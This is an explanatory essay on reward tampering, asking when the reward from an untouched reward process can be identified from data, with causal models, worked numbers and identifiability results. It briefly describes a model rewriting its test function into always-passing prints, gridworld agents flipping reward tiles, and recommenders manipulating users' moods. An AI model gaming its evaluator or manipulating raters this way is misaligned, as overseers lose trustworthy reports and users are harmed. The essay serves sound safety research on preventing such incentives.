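# When can the reward an agent would have received from an untouched reward process be estimated from data?

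## What is the reward an agent would have received from an untouched reward process?

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives numbers called rewards, and learns to make their total as large as possible. The reward process is everything that turns what happened into the reward the agent receives, including sensors, code, human raters and any updates to them. For example, a few lines of code may compare a program's output with the right answer, or a person may read a summary and mark it. The designers usually keep some way to correct the scoring later.

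The reward process is in the same world as the agent, so the agent's actions can change it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a language model that trains on coding problems with write access to the function that tests its solutions. The model learns to replace the function's checks with print statements that always pass. The set-up is deliberately artificial, and in a real coding product the simple fix would be to remove the write access. That fix isn't available when the evaluator is human. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group that people have to observe a system's behaviour before they can evaluate it, so the behaviour always has a chance to influence them. For example, a recommender system rewarded for "likes" may collect more of them by making its users more emotional.

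One proposed remedy is to train the agent on the reward its results would have earned if its actions had not affected the reward process. Nobody can observe this reward, so it has to be inferred. For example, if a post has agitated a user, we can only infer what that user would have liked in a calmer mood. The remedy therefore depends on how accurate the inference is, and some versions of this reward can't be determined from any amount of observational or experimental data.

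### A reward function that the agent can change

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), provides the usual starting model. It builds on a Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent's surroundings. At each time step the world is in some state S, the agent picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. The reward is ordinarily a fixed function of the state. In this model it also depends on a parameter Θ, which represents the reward function currently in use, and is written R(S;Θ). Θ can change from one step to the next, through the designers' updates or the agent's actions. The model therefore distinguishes the observed reward R(S;Θ), which the agent receives, from the intended reward R(S;Θ*), where Θ* is the parameter the designers would like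 to have in place.

Their example is a gridworld, a simulated board where the agent moves between squares and pushes rocks and diamonds. Its task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. One parameter sets the reward for each diamond there, and another sets the reward for each rock. Each parameter has a tile on the board, and it flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on that tile. There is also a user on the board, and visiting the user sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the reward function in use wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. An agent that maximises observed reward will set both parameters to +1 and then push all the rocks and diamonds it can into the goal area. Each rock there then adds 1 to the observed reward and subtracts 1 from the intended reward.

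Some changes to Θ are not tampering. For example, a visit to the user changes Θ in a way the designers want. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering relative to the conditions under which the designers expect the running reward function to come to match the intended one. In the gridworld, the conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the parameter tiles. An untouched reward process can therefore still change. If the gridworld's reward function were frozen at the start, it would reward the agent for rocks forever.

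### Scoring the agent by the reward function it would have faced

The idea of a reward that depends on what would have happened is a little older than this model. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke defined an agent's reward by what would happen if the agent had always followed a default policy (a rule for choosing actions). Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago has no way to interfere, but an agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the message itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour "if we had not turned you on", it can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what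 would otherwise have been there. Armstrong and colleagues generalise this into a method for making a reward-learning process uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends on facts about the environment and not on the agent's conduct.

They also tested the method in simulation. An agent can collect money, worth 10 if its proper career is banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its proper career is medicine, and it loses 0.1 with every step. It learns which career is proper by asking a parent, and in one version both parents would answer "doctor". The ordinary learner scores highest by its own reward function if it never asks. That function then stays an even mixture of the two careers, and going for the money scores 4.9, but the same behaviour scores −0.1 under the reward function the parents would have named. The counterfactual agent, whose default policy is to go and ask the mother,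 heads straight for the stethoscope and scores 0.9. This is an improvement, but Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows the causal graph of its environment and the relevant probabilities. With that knowledge, the agent can calculate what the mother would have answered, which is harder for an agent that has only data.

Everitt and colleagues use the same idea in what they call a counterfactual reward function agent. The designers first choose a safe policy, a fixed way of acting that they assume leaves the reward process alone. To judge a plan, the agent predicts the states the plan would lead to. It then predicts the reward functions that would have been running had it followed the safe policy instead, and adds up the rewards those functions assign to the plan's states. The path-specific objective, which Ward and colleagues discuss, rests on a similar substitution. In the gridworld,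 the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that, under this policy, the reward function would have rewarded collecting diamonds. It therefore collects diamonds and gains nothing by flipping the tiles.

The counterfactual agent's behavior depends heavily on the choice of safe policy. If the designers had chosen "stand still", the user would never have corrected the reward function, and the counterfactual agent would collect rocks, as the uncorrected function specifies. Everitt and colleagues mention a related drawback: the agent may ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

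Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that infers the designers' wishes directly. It treats Θ* as an unknown and updates its beliefs about it from what the user does, so it needs to know how probable each piece of user behaviour is under each possible Θ*. It cannot learn those probabilities from data because it never observes Θ*, so the designers have to supply them. A standard assumption such as "users act more or less rationally" will not describe a user whom the agent has manipulated. Everitt and colleagues write that the counterfactual agent avoids this problem by learning to estimate the reward function it would have faced, provided that the reward function comes from "learnable and stable causal mechanisms that work the same" in the actual world and in the world of the safe policy.

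The approach depends mostly on that condition, but Everitt and colleagues do not prove that it is enough and instead refer the reader to the general theory of counterfactuals. Their pseudo-code also requires more than the condition suggests. It needs a prior distribution over Θ* and a model of how the running reward function depends on Θ*, which looks much like the specification problem they wanted to avoid. It also samples the counterfactual reward functions afresh, given only the starting state, Θ* and the safe policy, so it leaves out any other chance event that would have affected the user in both worlds, such as a bad night's sleep.

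### A smaller example, with numbers

In a simple example, an agent writes a program, and an evaluator either checks it properly or passes everything. The agent can choose A=0, the safe policy, which leaves the evaluator alone, or A=1, the candidate action, such as rewriting the program together with its tests. S=1 means that the task is done. Θ is the evaluator state, the part of the reward process that the agent's actions may change, and Θ=1 means that the evaluator passes everything. The reward R is 1 if S=1 or Θ=1, and 0 otherwise. The candidate action improves the work, raising the probability that S=1 from 0.4 to 0.6, but it also damages the evaluator, raising the probability that Θ=1 from 0.2 to 0.7.

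Suppose the chance events that affect S are independent of those that affect Θ. The agent misses its reward only when the task fails and the evaluator is checking properly. Under A=1 this happens with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the expected observed reward is 0.88. Under A=0 the probability is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the expected observed reward is 0.52. An agent that learns from observed reward will learn to choose A=1, and the gain of 0.36 combines the effects of better work and a laxer evaluator.

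To state precisely what reward the agent would have received from an untouched reward process, we need a structural causal model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines this kind of model by four components: the variables inside the model, background variables that nobody records, a function for each inside variable that computes it from its direct causes and some of the background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine every variable inside the model.

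Here the inside variables are A, S, Θ and R. For the background, let U_S and U_Θ be two independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. Set S=1 when U_S is below 0.4 under A=0, or below 0.6 under A=1. Set Θ=1 when U_Θ is below 0.2 under A=0, or below 0.7 under A=1. These functions reproduce all the probabilities above. (They are not the only ones that do, which will matter shortly.)

The intervention do(A=1) replaces whatever normally determines A with the constant 1 and leaves every other function unchanged. The potential response S₁ is the value that S takes after do(A=1), for given background values. S₀, Θ₀ and Θ₁ are defined the same way. The untouched reward of the candidate action is then R(S₁;Θ₀), which scores the results of A=1 using the evaluator as it would have been under A=0.

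| What happens | U_S, U_Θ | S₀, S₁ | Θ₀, Θ₁ | Observed reward under A=1 | Observed reward under A=0 | Untouched reward of A=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action gets the task done | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The action only makes the evaluator lax | 0.8, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The evaluator is lax in any case | 0.8, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The observed reward under A=1 is the same in every row, so it doesn't distinguish good work from a corrupted evaluator. The untouched reward is what an evaluator that is still checking would give the agent's actual work. This can differ from what the agent would have received by following the safe policy. When the action completes the task, the evaluator would give the agent's work a 1, while the safe policy would have received 0.

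### Untouched does not mean correct

In the bottom row, the task fails but the untouched reward is still 1. The agent did nothing to the evaluator, which was already lax. If the designers want to reward only finished tasks, the intended reward is S, which is 0 in this row.

Ward and colleagues separate the same two failures in human feedback. A rater may make an ordinary mistake, such as approving a credible-sounding summary that leaves out the key points, and would do the same for any equally credible-sounding summary, whoever wrote it. A recommender that alters its user's mood to win approval changes the standard of judgement itself. The untouched reward removes the second kind of error and keeps the first. In the numerical example, the expected reward under the safe policy is 0.52 and the expected intended reward is 0.40. The difference of 0.12 comes from the evaluator's leniency, because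 the task fails with probability 0.6 and the evaluator passes a failed task with probability 0.2. A perfect estimate of the untouched reward would still reward such failures. Everitt and colleagues accept this limit on their whole programme, since removing the incentive to tamper leaves open how to specify a good reward function.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three levels by the activity each requires: seeing, doing or imagining. Seeing questions are about what happened, such as how often the agent earned the reward in the logged episodes where it took A=1. Doing questions are about the effect of an intervention, such as how often the agent would earn the reward if someone made it take A=1 in every episode. Under independent noise, that is the 0.88 above. Imagining questions are about how a case that has already happened would have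 gone under a conflicting condition. For example, if an episode had A=1 and earned a reward, would the same work have earned it from the evaluator that A=0 would have left in place?

The levels can give very different answers. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where doctors give one treatment (the old-age treatment) to the oldest fifth of patients and another (the standard treatment) to everyone else. Age also affects recovery, but the records omit it. With the adjustable number in their model set to 0.2, the recorded recovery rate is 25% on the standard treatment and zero on the old-age treatment. But if the clinic gave everyone the standard treatment, 20% would recover, and if it gave everyone the old-age treatment, 40% would. Age is an unobserved confounder, an unrecorded common cause of two variables in the analysis. An agent that tends to take A=1 on easy tasks would confound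 its own logs in the same way.

A randomized trial solves that problem because the experimenter, not the patient's age, decides the treatment. But a trial does not reach the third level because, as Shpitser and Pearl (2012) point out in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, nobody can run an experiment in which the same person both receives and does not receive a treatment. A question about what would happen to the same person in both cases still has a definite meaning in a structural causal model. To answer it, one evaluates the model under A=0 and under A=1 with the same background values, then adds up the probability of all the background values for which the statement in question is true. This calculation requires the model's functions and the distribution of the background values, which data reveal only in part.

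### When data settle the answer

A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every causal model that fits the assumptions and the available data. Identifiability therefore depends on which data are available. Shpitser and Pearl assume a causal diagram, which shows which variables may directly affect which, and suppose that the investigator has the results of every possible experiment on the recorded variables. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) allows for any given collection of observational and experimental distributions, which is closer to what a laboratory has. If a quantity is not identifiable, more episodes make the estimates of those distributions more precise, but the distributions are still compatible with more than one value of the quantity.

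Shpitser and Pearl prove such a failure by constructing two models that match on all the data but give different values for the quantity. In the numerical example, the quantity can be how often the evaluator would pass everything under both actions, that is, the probability that Θ₀=1 and Θ₁=1 in the same episode. In the model above, Θ₁=1 when U_Θ is below 0.7 and Θ₀=1 when it is below 0.2, so both hold whenever U_Θ is below 0.2, and the probability is 0.2. A second model differs only in that, under A=1, the evaluator passes everything when U_Θ is 0.3 or more. The probability of Θ₁=1 is still 0.7, and any experiment on A, S, Θ or R gives the same results as before. But Θ₀=1 still requires U_Θ to be below 0.2, so Θ₀=1 and Θ₁=1 never occur together and the probability is 0.

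The mechanisms in both models are stable, meaning they are the same functions whichever action the agent takes. With unlimited trials, an agent could learn the probabilities of Θ under each action to any precision, but it still could not tell whether the answer was 0.2 or 0.

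## Which versions of the question can ordinary experiments answer?

"The reward without tampering" could mean any of three quantities. The first is the average reward the agent would collect by following the safe policy, E[R(S₀;Θ₀)], where E stands for the average over episodes. The second is the average untouched reward of the candidate action, E[R(S₁;Θ₀)]. The third concerns a single past episode. If the agent took A=1 and the evaluator passed a failed task, would the evaluator have passed the same work under A=0?

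The average reward under the safe policy is an interventional quantity because S₀ and Θ₀ both belong to the world where A=0. An experimenter can make the agent take A=0 in many episodes and average the rewards. With independent noises, the average is 0.52. If a hidden factor linked S and Θ, the true average might differ, but the trial would still measure it correctly because S₀ and Θ₀ occur together in every episode. This average is a useful baseline, but it gives no information about the quality of the work under A=1.

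The other two quantities involve conditions that cannot occur in the same episode. R(S₁;Θ₀) combines the task result under A=1 with the evaluator under A=0, but each episode has only one value of A. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes the same difficulty in medicine. A drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To measure the drug's effect apart from the aspirin's, a doctor would have to give each patient the drug along with exactly as much aspirin as that patient would have taken without the drug. Two randomized groups are not enough, because nobody can observe how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken if untreated.

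For the single episode, someone who knew the full structural causal model could compute an answer in three steps, which *Computational Identifiability* (2026) lists as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses what happened to narrow down the background values. In the model with uniform noise, a failed task and a lax evaluator under A=1 mean that U_S was at least 0.6 and U_Θ was below 0.7. The action step changes A to 0 for the evaluator, and prediction works out what the evaluator would then have been. It would have been lax only if U_Θ was below 0.2, so the failed work would still have earned its reward with probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. In the alternative model, where the evaluator under A=1 is lax when U_Θ is 0.3 or more, the same calculation gives 0. The noises of S and Θ are independent in both models, and the average untouched reward is the same in both. Data can therefore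 settle the average and still leave the single case open, although they do put bounds on it. (If the task had succeeded, there would be nothing to work out, since finished work earns 1 from either kind of evaluator.)

### The average untouched reward in numbers

In the running example, the untouched reward of A=1 is 1 when S₁=1 or Θ₀=1. Adding the two probabilities counts the overlap twice, so the average is

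E[R(S₁;Θ₀)] = P(S₁=1) + P(Θ₀=1) − P(S₁=1 and Θ₀=1) = 0.6 + 0.2 − P(S₁=1 and Θ₀=1).

A trial that randomizes A supplies the 0.6 from its A=1 episodes and the 0.2 from its A=0 episodes. It can't supply the last term, because no episode contains both S₁ and Θ₀. If the noises are independent, the last term is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the average untouched reward is 0.68.

The candidate action's gain through the task is then 0.68 − 0.52 = 0.16, whereas comparing observed rewards gives a gain of 0.36. The other 0.20 comes from the damage to the evaluator. Pearl calls a quantity like the 0.16 a natural direct effect, which is the effect of an action when some intermediate variable keeps the value it would have had without the action.

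Measuring the value of tampering separately and subtracting it from the total effect can give the wrong value for the task. Suppose the evaluator changes as it would under A=1 while the work stays as it would be under A=0. With independent noises, the average reward rises from 0.52 to 0.82, a gain of 0.30. Subtracting that from the total effect of 0.36 leaves only 0.06 for the task. This is too low because a lax evaluator adds reward only when the task fails, and tasks fail more often under A=0. Pearl proves an identity that avoids this error. The total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the effect of restoring the evaluator while the new work stays in place. Here that is 0.16 − (−0.20) = 0.36.

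### Two models that no trial can tell apart

The figure of 0.68 depends on the independence assumption, which the trial doesn't test. Let U, V and W be independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. The candidate action gets the task done (S₁=1) when U is below 0.6, and the safe action gets it done (S₀=1) when V is below 0.4. The candidate action leaves the evaluator lax (Θ₁=1) when W is below 0.7. Whether the evaluator is lax under the safe action (Θ₀=1) depends on U, and two models differ only in how. In the "overlap" model, Θ₀=1 when U is below 0.2, so the evaluator is lax under the safe action only in episodes where the candidate action would have succeeded. In the "no-overlap" model, Θ₀=1 when U is 0.8 or more, so it is lax only where the candidate action would have failed.

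| | Overlap | Independent noises | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward in trials with A=0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Average reward in trials with A=1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| P(S₁=1 and Θ₀=1) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Average untouched reward of A=1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gain through the task | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The three models agree on more than the averages. In trials with A=0, the task result depends on V and the evaluator on U, so the two are independent. In trials with A=1, they depend on U and W respectively, so they are again independent. S and Θ are therefore uncorrelated within each group in all three models. Setting S or Θ by hand wouldn't distinguish the models either.

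These models are contrived. A real hidden factor that affected both S₁ and Θ₀ would probably also affect S₀, which would tend to make S₀ and Θ₀ correlated in the A=0 episodes. Such a correlation is a good reason to distrust the 0.68, but its absence doesn't prove the 0.68 right. The difference between the models could also change a decision. If another action had an untouched reward of 0.7, the candidate action would be better than it in the no-overlap model and worse in the overlap model.

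A more powerful learner would face the same problem. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies structural causal models whose functions are neural networks. It proves that such a network model can reproduce any structural causal model at all three levels (seeing, doing and imagining), but that matching the true model at a lower level almost never guarantees a match at a higher one. The exceptions have measure zero among all causal models. An agent could fit every trial in the table perfectly with such a network and still compute either 0.60 or 0.80 from it. The theorem is about whole levels, so particular counterfactuals may still be identifiable, especially when the designers know something about the causal structure.

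### The one-step formula

Pearl gives conditions under which experiments do determine the average. Let C be some recorded facts about an episode that neither the action nor the evaluator state affects, such as the type of task. Suppose that, among episodes with the same C, the reward that A=1 would earn from an evaluator fixed at θ is independent of the evaluator state that A=0 would have left, for each θ. Then

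E[R(S₁;Θ₀)] = Σ_c P(C=c) Σ_θ E[R | do(A=1, Θ=θ), C=c] × P(Θ=θ | do(A=0), C=c).

Each factor comes from an experiment. Experimenters get the expected reward by setting both the action and the evaluator state within each type of task, and they get the distribution of Θ by setting only the action. The formula then averages the rewards, weighting each evaluator state by its probability under the safe policy. In the running example with independent noises, C is not needed. A checking evaluator gives the candidate action an average reward of 0.6 and has weight 0.8, while a lax one always gives a reward of 1 and has weight 0.2, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68.

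The gain of 0.16 can be interpreted similarly. The candidate action raises the average reward from 0.4 to 0.6 when the evaluator checks properly and adds nothing when the evaluator is lax. Weighting these gains of 0.2 and 0 by 0.8 and 0.2, respectively, gives 0.16.

The experiments on Θ may be impossible, because nobody can set a human rater's standards. The designers can do without them if they know the scoring rule R(S;Θ), can record S and Θ, and are confident that the evaluator state doesn't affect the task. For each type of task, they can then take the distribution of S from trials with A=1 and the distribution of Θ from trials with A=0, and calculate the reward for every combination of S and Θ.

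Taking the recorded facts C into account can change the estimate. Suppose half the tasks are familiar ones, on which the candidate action succeeds with probability 0.9 and the evaluator under A=0 is lax with probability 0.3. On the other half, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. The overall probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.2. If S₁ and Θ₀ are independent within each type of task, the average untouched reward is 0.93 on familiar tasks and 0.37 on the others, or 0.65 overall. A designer who ignored the type of task would get 0.68, which is too high. If nobody had recorded the type of task, it would be an unobserved confounder, and such confounders are a serious problem in feedback data.

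The independence condition can also fail without any hidden common cause, if the results of the work change the evaluator. For example, a rater who sees a polished summary may become less careful. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) say they want to train on effects that experiments don't identify, except over one time step. Their agent maximises the utility it would get if the "delicate" parts of the world, such as a user's preferences, were as they would be under a default action. They define the objective as a gain over the default action, but subtracting the default action's utility doesn't change which action is best, because that utility is the same whichever action the agent considers.

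In practice, Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating how the delicate state would have developed and using that estimate to calculate the reward. If the estimate is a fresh random draw of Θ₀, independent of the noise in the actual episode, the average is 0.68 in all three columns of the table. The sampling procedure of Everitt and colleagues has the same effect for any chance event that it draws afresh. Farquhar and colleagues tolerate estimates that are sometimes inaccurate because they still remove the agent's incentive to control the delicate state. This is a fair defence if the aim is only to stop the agent from gaining by tampering, since it is then enough that the agent's action can't change the evaluator used in the calculation. If the designers also want to rank actions by the reward an untouched evaluator would have given, they need the probability that S₁=1 and Θ₀=1 together,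 and by using a fresh draw they assume a value for it.

### Which counterfactuals experiments can test

Shpitser and Pearl (2008) state in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* that, if X is a direct cause of Y, the joint distribution of Y's responses to two different values of X is not identifiable, even from every possible experiment on the recorded variables. They explain that each experiment reveals the distribution in only one world, so it never shows both responses together. The two responses share the same background noise, so they are usually dependent, and multiplying their separate probabilities doesn't give the joint probability. This result applies to Θ₀ and Θ₁, which is why the single-episode question has no settled answer even when the noises of S and Θ are independent.

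A companion result, which covers S₁ and Θ₀, is that if X directly causes two variables that also share a hidden cause, the joint distribution of one variable's response to one value of X and the other's response to a different value is not identifiable either. The simplest form of Shpitser and Pearl's proof uses a hidden coin. In the first model, S and Θ both copy the coin and ignore A. In the second, both copy the coin when A=0 and take the opposite value when A=1. In both models, S and Θ are equal in every trial, and each is 1 half the time. But S₁ and Θ₀ are always equal in the first model and never equal in the second. Under the reward rule of the running example, the average untouched reward is 0.5 in one model and 1 in the other.

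Some questions with conflicting conditions can be answered. Suppose an agent that is free to choose takes A=1 in half its episodes, and its average logged reward is 0.60 in the episodes where it takes A=0. In a separate randomized trial, A=0 earns an average of 0.52 across all kinds of episodes. Since 0.52 is the average of the two halves, A=0 would have earned an average of 0.44 in the episodes where the agent chose A=1. Shpitser and Pearl point out that this method works for any causal diagram if there are only two actions. With three or more, the subtraction leaves several unknowns, and whether there is an answer depends on the diagram. The 0.44 is still not an untouched reward for A=1, because it is the reward for the work that A=0 would have produced.

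A question that refers to conflicting conditions can still be answerable, and Shpitser and Pearl give an exact criterion for when it is. They draw a graph with one copy of the system for each world the question mentions. All the copies share the same background variables, and they merge any variables that must be equal. They then group variables that share hidden causes, directly or through a chain. Two copies of one variable, such as Θ₀ and Θ₁, fall in the same group because they share their noise. The question is unanswerable exactly when some group depends on conflicting values of the same direct cause. With independent noises, S₁ and Θ₀ belong to different groups, so the question can be answered even though S₁ needs A=1 and Θ₀ needs A=0. A hidden common cause would put them in one group, and the conflict would then make the question unanswerable.

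### What the algorithms take in and return

Shpitser and Pearl turned this criterion into two algorithms. ID* takes a causal diagram and a list of counterfactual events, such as "S₁=1 and Θ₀=1". It returns either FAIL or a formula for their joint probability in terms of experimental distributions. IDC* handles conditional questions, so it also takes a list of events as evidence, such as what happened in a logged episode. It returns a formula, FAIL, or UNDEFINED if the evidence has probability zero. Neither algorithm needs the data or the functions in the causal model. *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid* (2022) describes software that implements both.

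Shpitser and Pearl prove that the algorithms are complete, meaning that when one of them returns FAIL, no other method could have found a formula from the same diagram and experiments. But a designer may know more than the diagram shows, for example that finished work earns 1 from any evaluator. That fact answers the single-episode question whenever the task succeeded.

The untouched reward isn't quite in the form that ID* accepts, because it is a nested counterfactual: the evaluator state inside one potential response is itself a potential response from another world. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, by Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, supplies the missing step. They prove that one can always replace a nested counterfactual with a sum over ordinary joint events. In the running example,

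P(R(S₁;Θ₀)=1) = Σ_θ P(R(S₁;θ)=1 and Θ₀=θ).

Methods that give a range instead of a single value can use the same rewriting, as in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026).

Correa and colleagues' CTFID algorithm takes a causal diagram, the counterfactual events, and the available observational and experimental distributions. It returns a formula for the probability of those events in terms of the distributions, or FAIL. A companion algorithm, COND-CTFID, does the same for conditional questions. It works on the conditional probability directly, so it can succeed even when the numerator and denominator share a factor that can't be determined from the data, provided that factor cancels.

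For the average untouched reward, CTFID introduces the task result S and splits the sum into factors, one for each group of variables that share hidden causes. With independent noises, the factors are P(S₁=s) and P(Θ₀=θ), which can be estimated by running a trial of each action. With a hidden common cause, there is a single factor, P(S₁=s and Θ₀=θ), which requires A to be 1 and 0 at once, so the algorithm fails. It can also fail if the agent chose its own actions in the logs and some hidden factor influenced both its choice and the evaluator. P(Θ₀=θ) then can't be estimated from the logs alone, and the investigator has to run a trial with A=0. The output is FAIL in both cases, so the investigator should check which factor caused it. Running the missing trial fixes the second failure, but more trials of the same kind will never fix the first.

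The completeness proof for CTFID has a technical gap. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) objects that the proof relies on causal models in which some combinations of values never occur, while identification results normally assume that every combination has positive probability. The paper gives a new proof under that assumption, but only for conditional effects of interventions, which are a narrower class than nested counterfactuals. The objection doesn't affect the formulas that CTFID returns, only the claim that FAIL always means the quantity can't be identified. It also doesn't make the quantity in the running example identifiable, because every combination of A, S and Θ has positive probability in both the overlap and no-overlap models if the experimenter randomizes A.

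All these results assume that an experiment sets a variable to one value and that everything downstream receives that value. Park and Lee (2026) note in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that some systems allow different mechanisms to receive different values of an input in the same case. If the task could receive A=1 while the evaluator received A=0, S₁ and Θ₀ would occur in the same episode, and an experimenter could count how often both were 1.

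## Why does the answer become unavailable when actions have delayed effects?

In the running example, the action affects the task and the evaluator directly, but on longer jobs it usually affects them through an intermediate step. Suppose the agent writes a draft of a program on Monday. The draft affects whether the finished program works on Friday (S), and it may make a reviewer who reads it on Tuesday more or less strict (Θ). Let W=1 if the draft is polished and W=0 if it is rough. The untouched reward of A=1 combines the program that would result from the draft written under A=1 with the strictness the reviewer would have after reading the draft written under A=0. W would need two values at once, but each episode has only one draft.

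In the one-step case, only A needed two values, which was not a problem because an experimenter chooses A. But W depends partly on chance, and the same chance events would have affected the draft under either action. So experiments don't show how often the values of W₀ and W₁ occur together, as with Θ₀ and Θ₁ earlier.

### Effects along some paths and not others

Pearl calls quantities of this kind path-specific effects. To define one, we mark each arrow in the causal diagram as active or blocked. An active arrow transmits the change from a reference action to a new one, while a blocked arrow transmits the value its source would have had under the reference action, given the same background noise. For the untouched reward, we block the arrow from the draft to the reviewer and keep the arrow from the draft to the program active.

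In an example from *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005), AZT, a harsh AIDS drug, can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and everything except the headaches directly affects survival. If the variables have no hidden common causes, experiments can show how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. Experiments can't show the same for antibiotics, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The calculation would need the pneumonia a patient gets with AZT for the direct path, and the pneumonia the same patient gets without AZT for the path through antibiotics.

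Farquhar and colleagues train on an objective that is an effect of this kind. They divide the state into a delicate part, which is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, and a robust part, which is everything else. Over several steps, they block every arrow that leads from an action or from the robust state into the delicate state, so the delicate state keeps the values it would have under the default actions.

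The robust state after the first action then plays the same role as the draft, because it affects both later rewards and the later delicate state. This is why experiments identify their objective only over one time step.

### One coin, two models

To see the problem, suppose that half of all drafts are polished (W=1), whichever action the agent takes. A polished draft always leads to a working program and impresses the reviewer so much that they pass everything. A rough draft does neither, so S=W and Θ=W. The reward is still 1 if S=1 or Θ=1. In model I, W does not depend on A. In model II, A=1 flips W, so every draft that would have been polished under A=0 comes out rough, and vice versa.

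| | Model I | Model II |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in trials with A=0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average reward in trials with A=1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward when the experimenter sets W=1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward when the experimenter sets W=0 | 0 | 0 |
| W₀ and W₁ in the same episode | always equal | always different |
| Average untouched reward of A=1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In both models, S, Θ and W are equal in every episode unless the experimenter sets S or Θ by hand, and setting them by hand also gives the same results in both models. The untouched reward is 1 when W₁=1 or W₀=1. In model I these two events always occur together, with probability 0.5, so the average untouched reward is 0.5. In model II exactly one of them occurs in every episode, so the untouched reward is always 1. If A=1 instead flips a fraction q of the drafts, chosen independently of how they would have turned out, the average untouched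 reward is 0.5 + 0.5q, so every value from 0.5 to 1 fits the data.

The proof by Shpitser and Pearl in the previous section used a similar pair of models, but with a hidden coin. Here the investigator records W and can set it, and no two variables share a hidden cause. Those conditions were enough to identify the average untouched reward in the one-step case, but adding a delay is enough to make it unidentifiable.

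In both models, the program works half the time and the average intended reward is therefore 0.5, but the failures happen in different episodes. In model II, the program fails under A=1 only in episodes where the reviewer would have been lax under A=0, so the untouched evaluator would have passed every failure.

The same problem can arise when, unlike in the example above, the action has a visible effect. Avin and colleagues show this with a pair of models. In the notation used here, W=1 with probability 2/3 under A=0 and 1/3 under A=1 in both models. W₀ and W₁ always differ in the first model and agree two-thirds of the time in the second. They add an outcome that is 1 if W₀, W₁ or a separate fair coin is 1, which is close to the reward rule above. The average outcome is 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second, although every experiment gives the same results in both.

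### The recanting witness

Avin and colleagues prove exactly when this problem arises in models without hidden common causes. A path is active if all its arrows are active, and blocked if at least one is blocked. Experiments fail to identify a path-specific effect if and only if there is some variable W, other than the action itself, with

- an active path from the action to W,
- an active path from W to the outcome, and
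- a blocked path from W to the outcome.

W is called a recanting witness because it behaves as if the action had one value along one path and a different value along the other, like a witness who changes their story. The one-step example has no recanting witness, because only A has both kinds of path to the reward and the theorem doesn't count A. In the simple case of the rater who becomes careless after seeing a polished summary, W is the task result S, because S affects the reward both directly and through the rater.

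The proof works by moving blocks upstream. If all the arrows that leave a variable are blocked, we can unblock them and block the arrows that enter it instead, without changing the effect. In the AZT example, the block on the painkillers' effect moves up to the arrow from headaches to painkillers, then to the arrow from AZT to headaches. All the blocks are now on arrows that leave the action, so only AZT needs two values in the calculation, and separate experiments supply each factor. The block on the antibiotics cannot move past pneumonia, because the arrow from pneumonia to survival is still active, and this makes pneumonia the recanting witness.

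If there are hidden common causes, a recanting witness still rules out identification, but the absence of one no longer guarantees identification. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points to Shpitser's generalisation for that case, the recanting district criterion.

Farquhar and colleagues state the theorem backwards when they cite it. They write that the effect is unidentifiable "if and only if there is no node W" with the relevant paths. Taken literally, this would make one-step effects the unidentifiable ones, contradicting their own exception for them. It looks like a slip, since they give the robust state after the first action as an example of such a node. The usual wording, as in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), is that the effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness. Their version also accepts any path from the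 action to W, whereas the original requires an active one. A variable that the action reaches only along blocked paths keeps its default value everywhere, so it causes no conflict. Neither error affects their conclusion that experiments don't identify the objective over several steps.

The same problem arises outside reward tampering. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) studies how much of the effect of one agent's action comes from the reactions of other agents in the same environment. The next state of the environment is a recanting witness in that setting, because it affects later states both directly and through the other agents' reactions. Almost any process that unfolds over time has a state like this.

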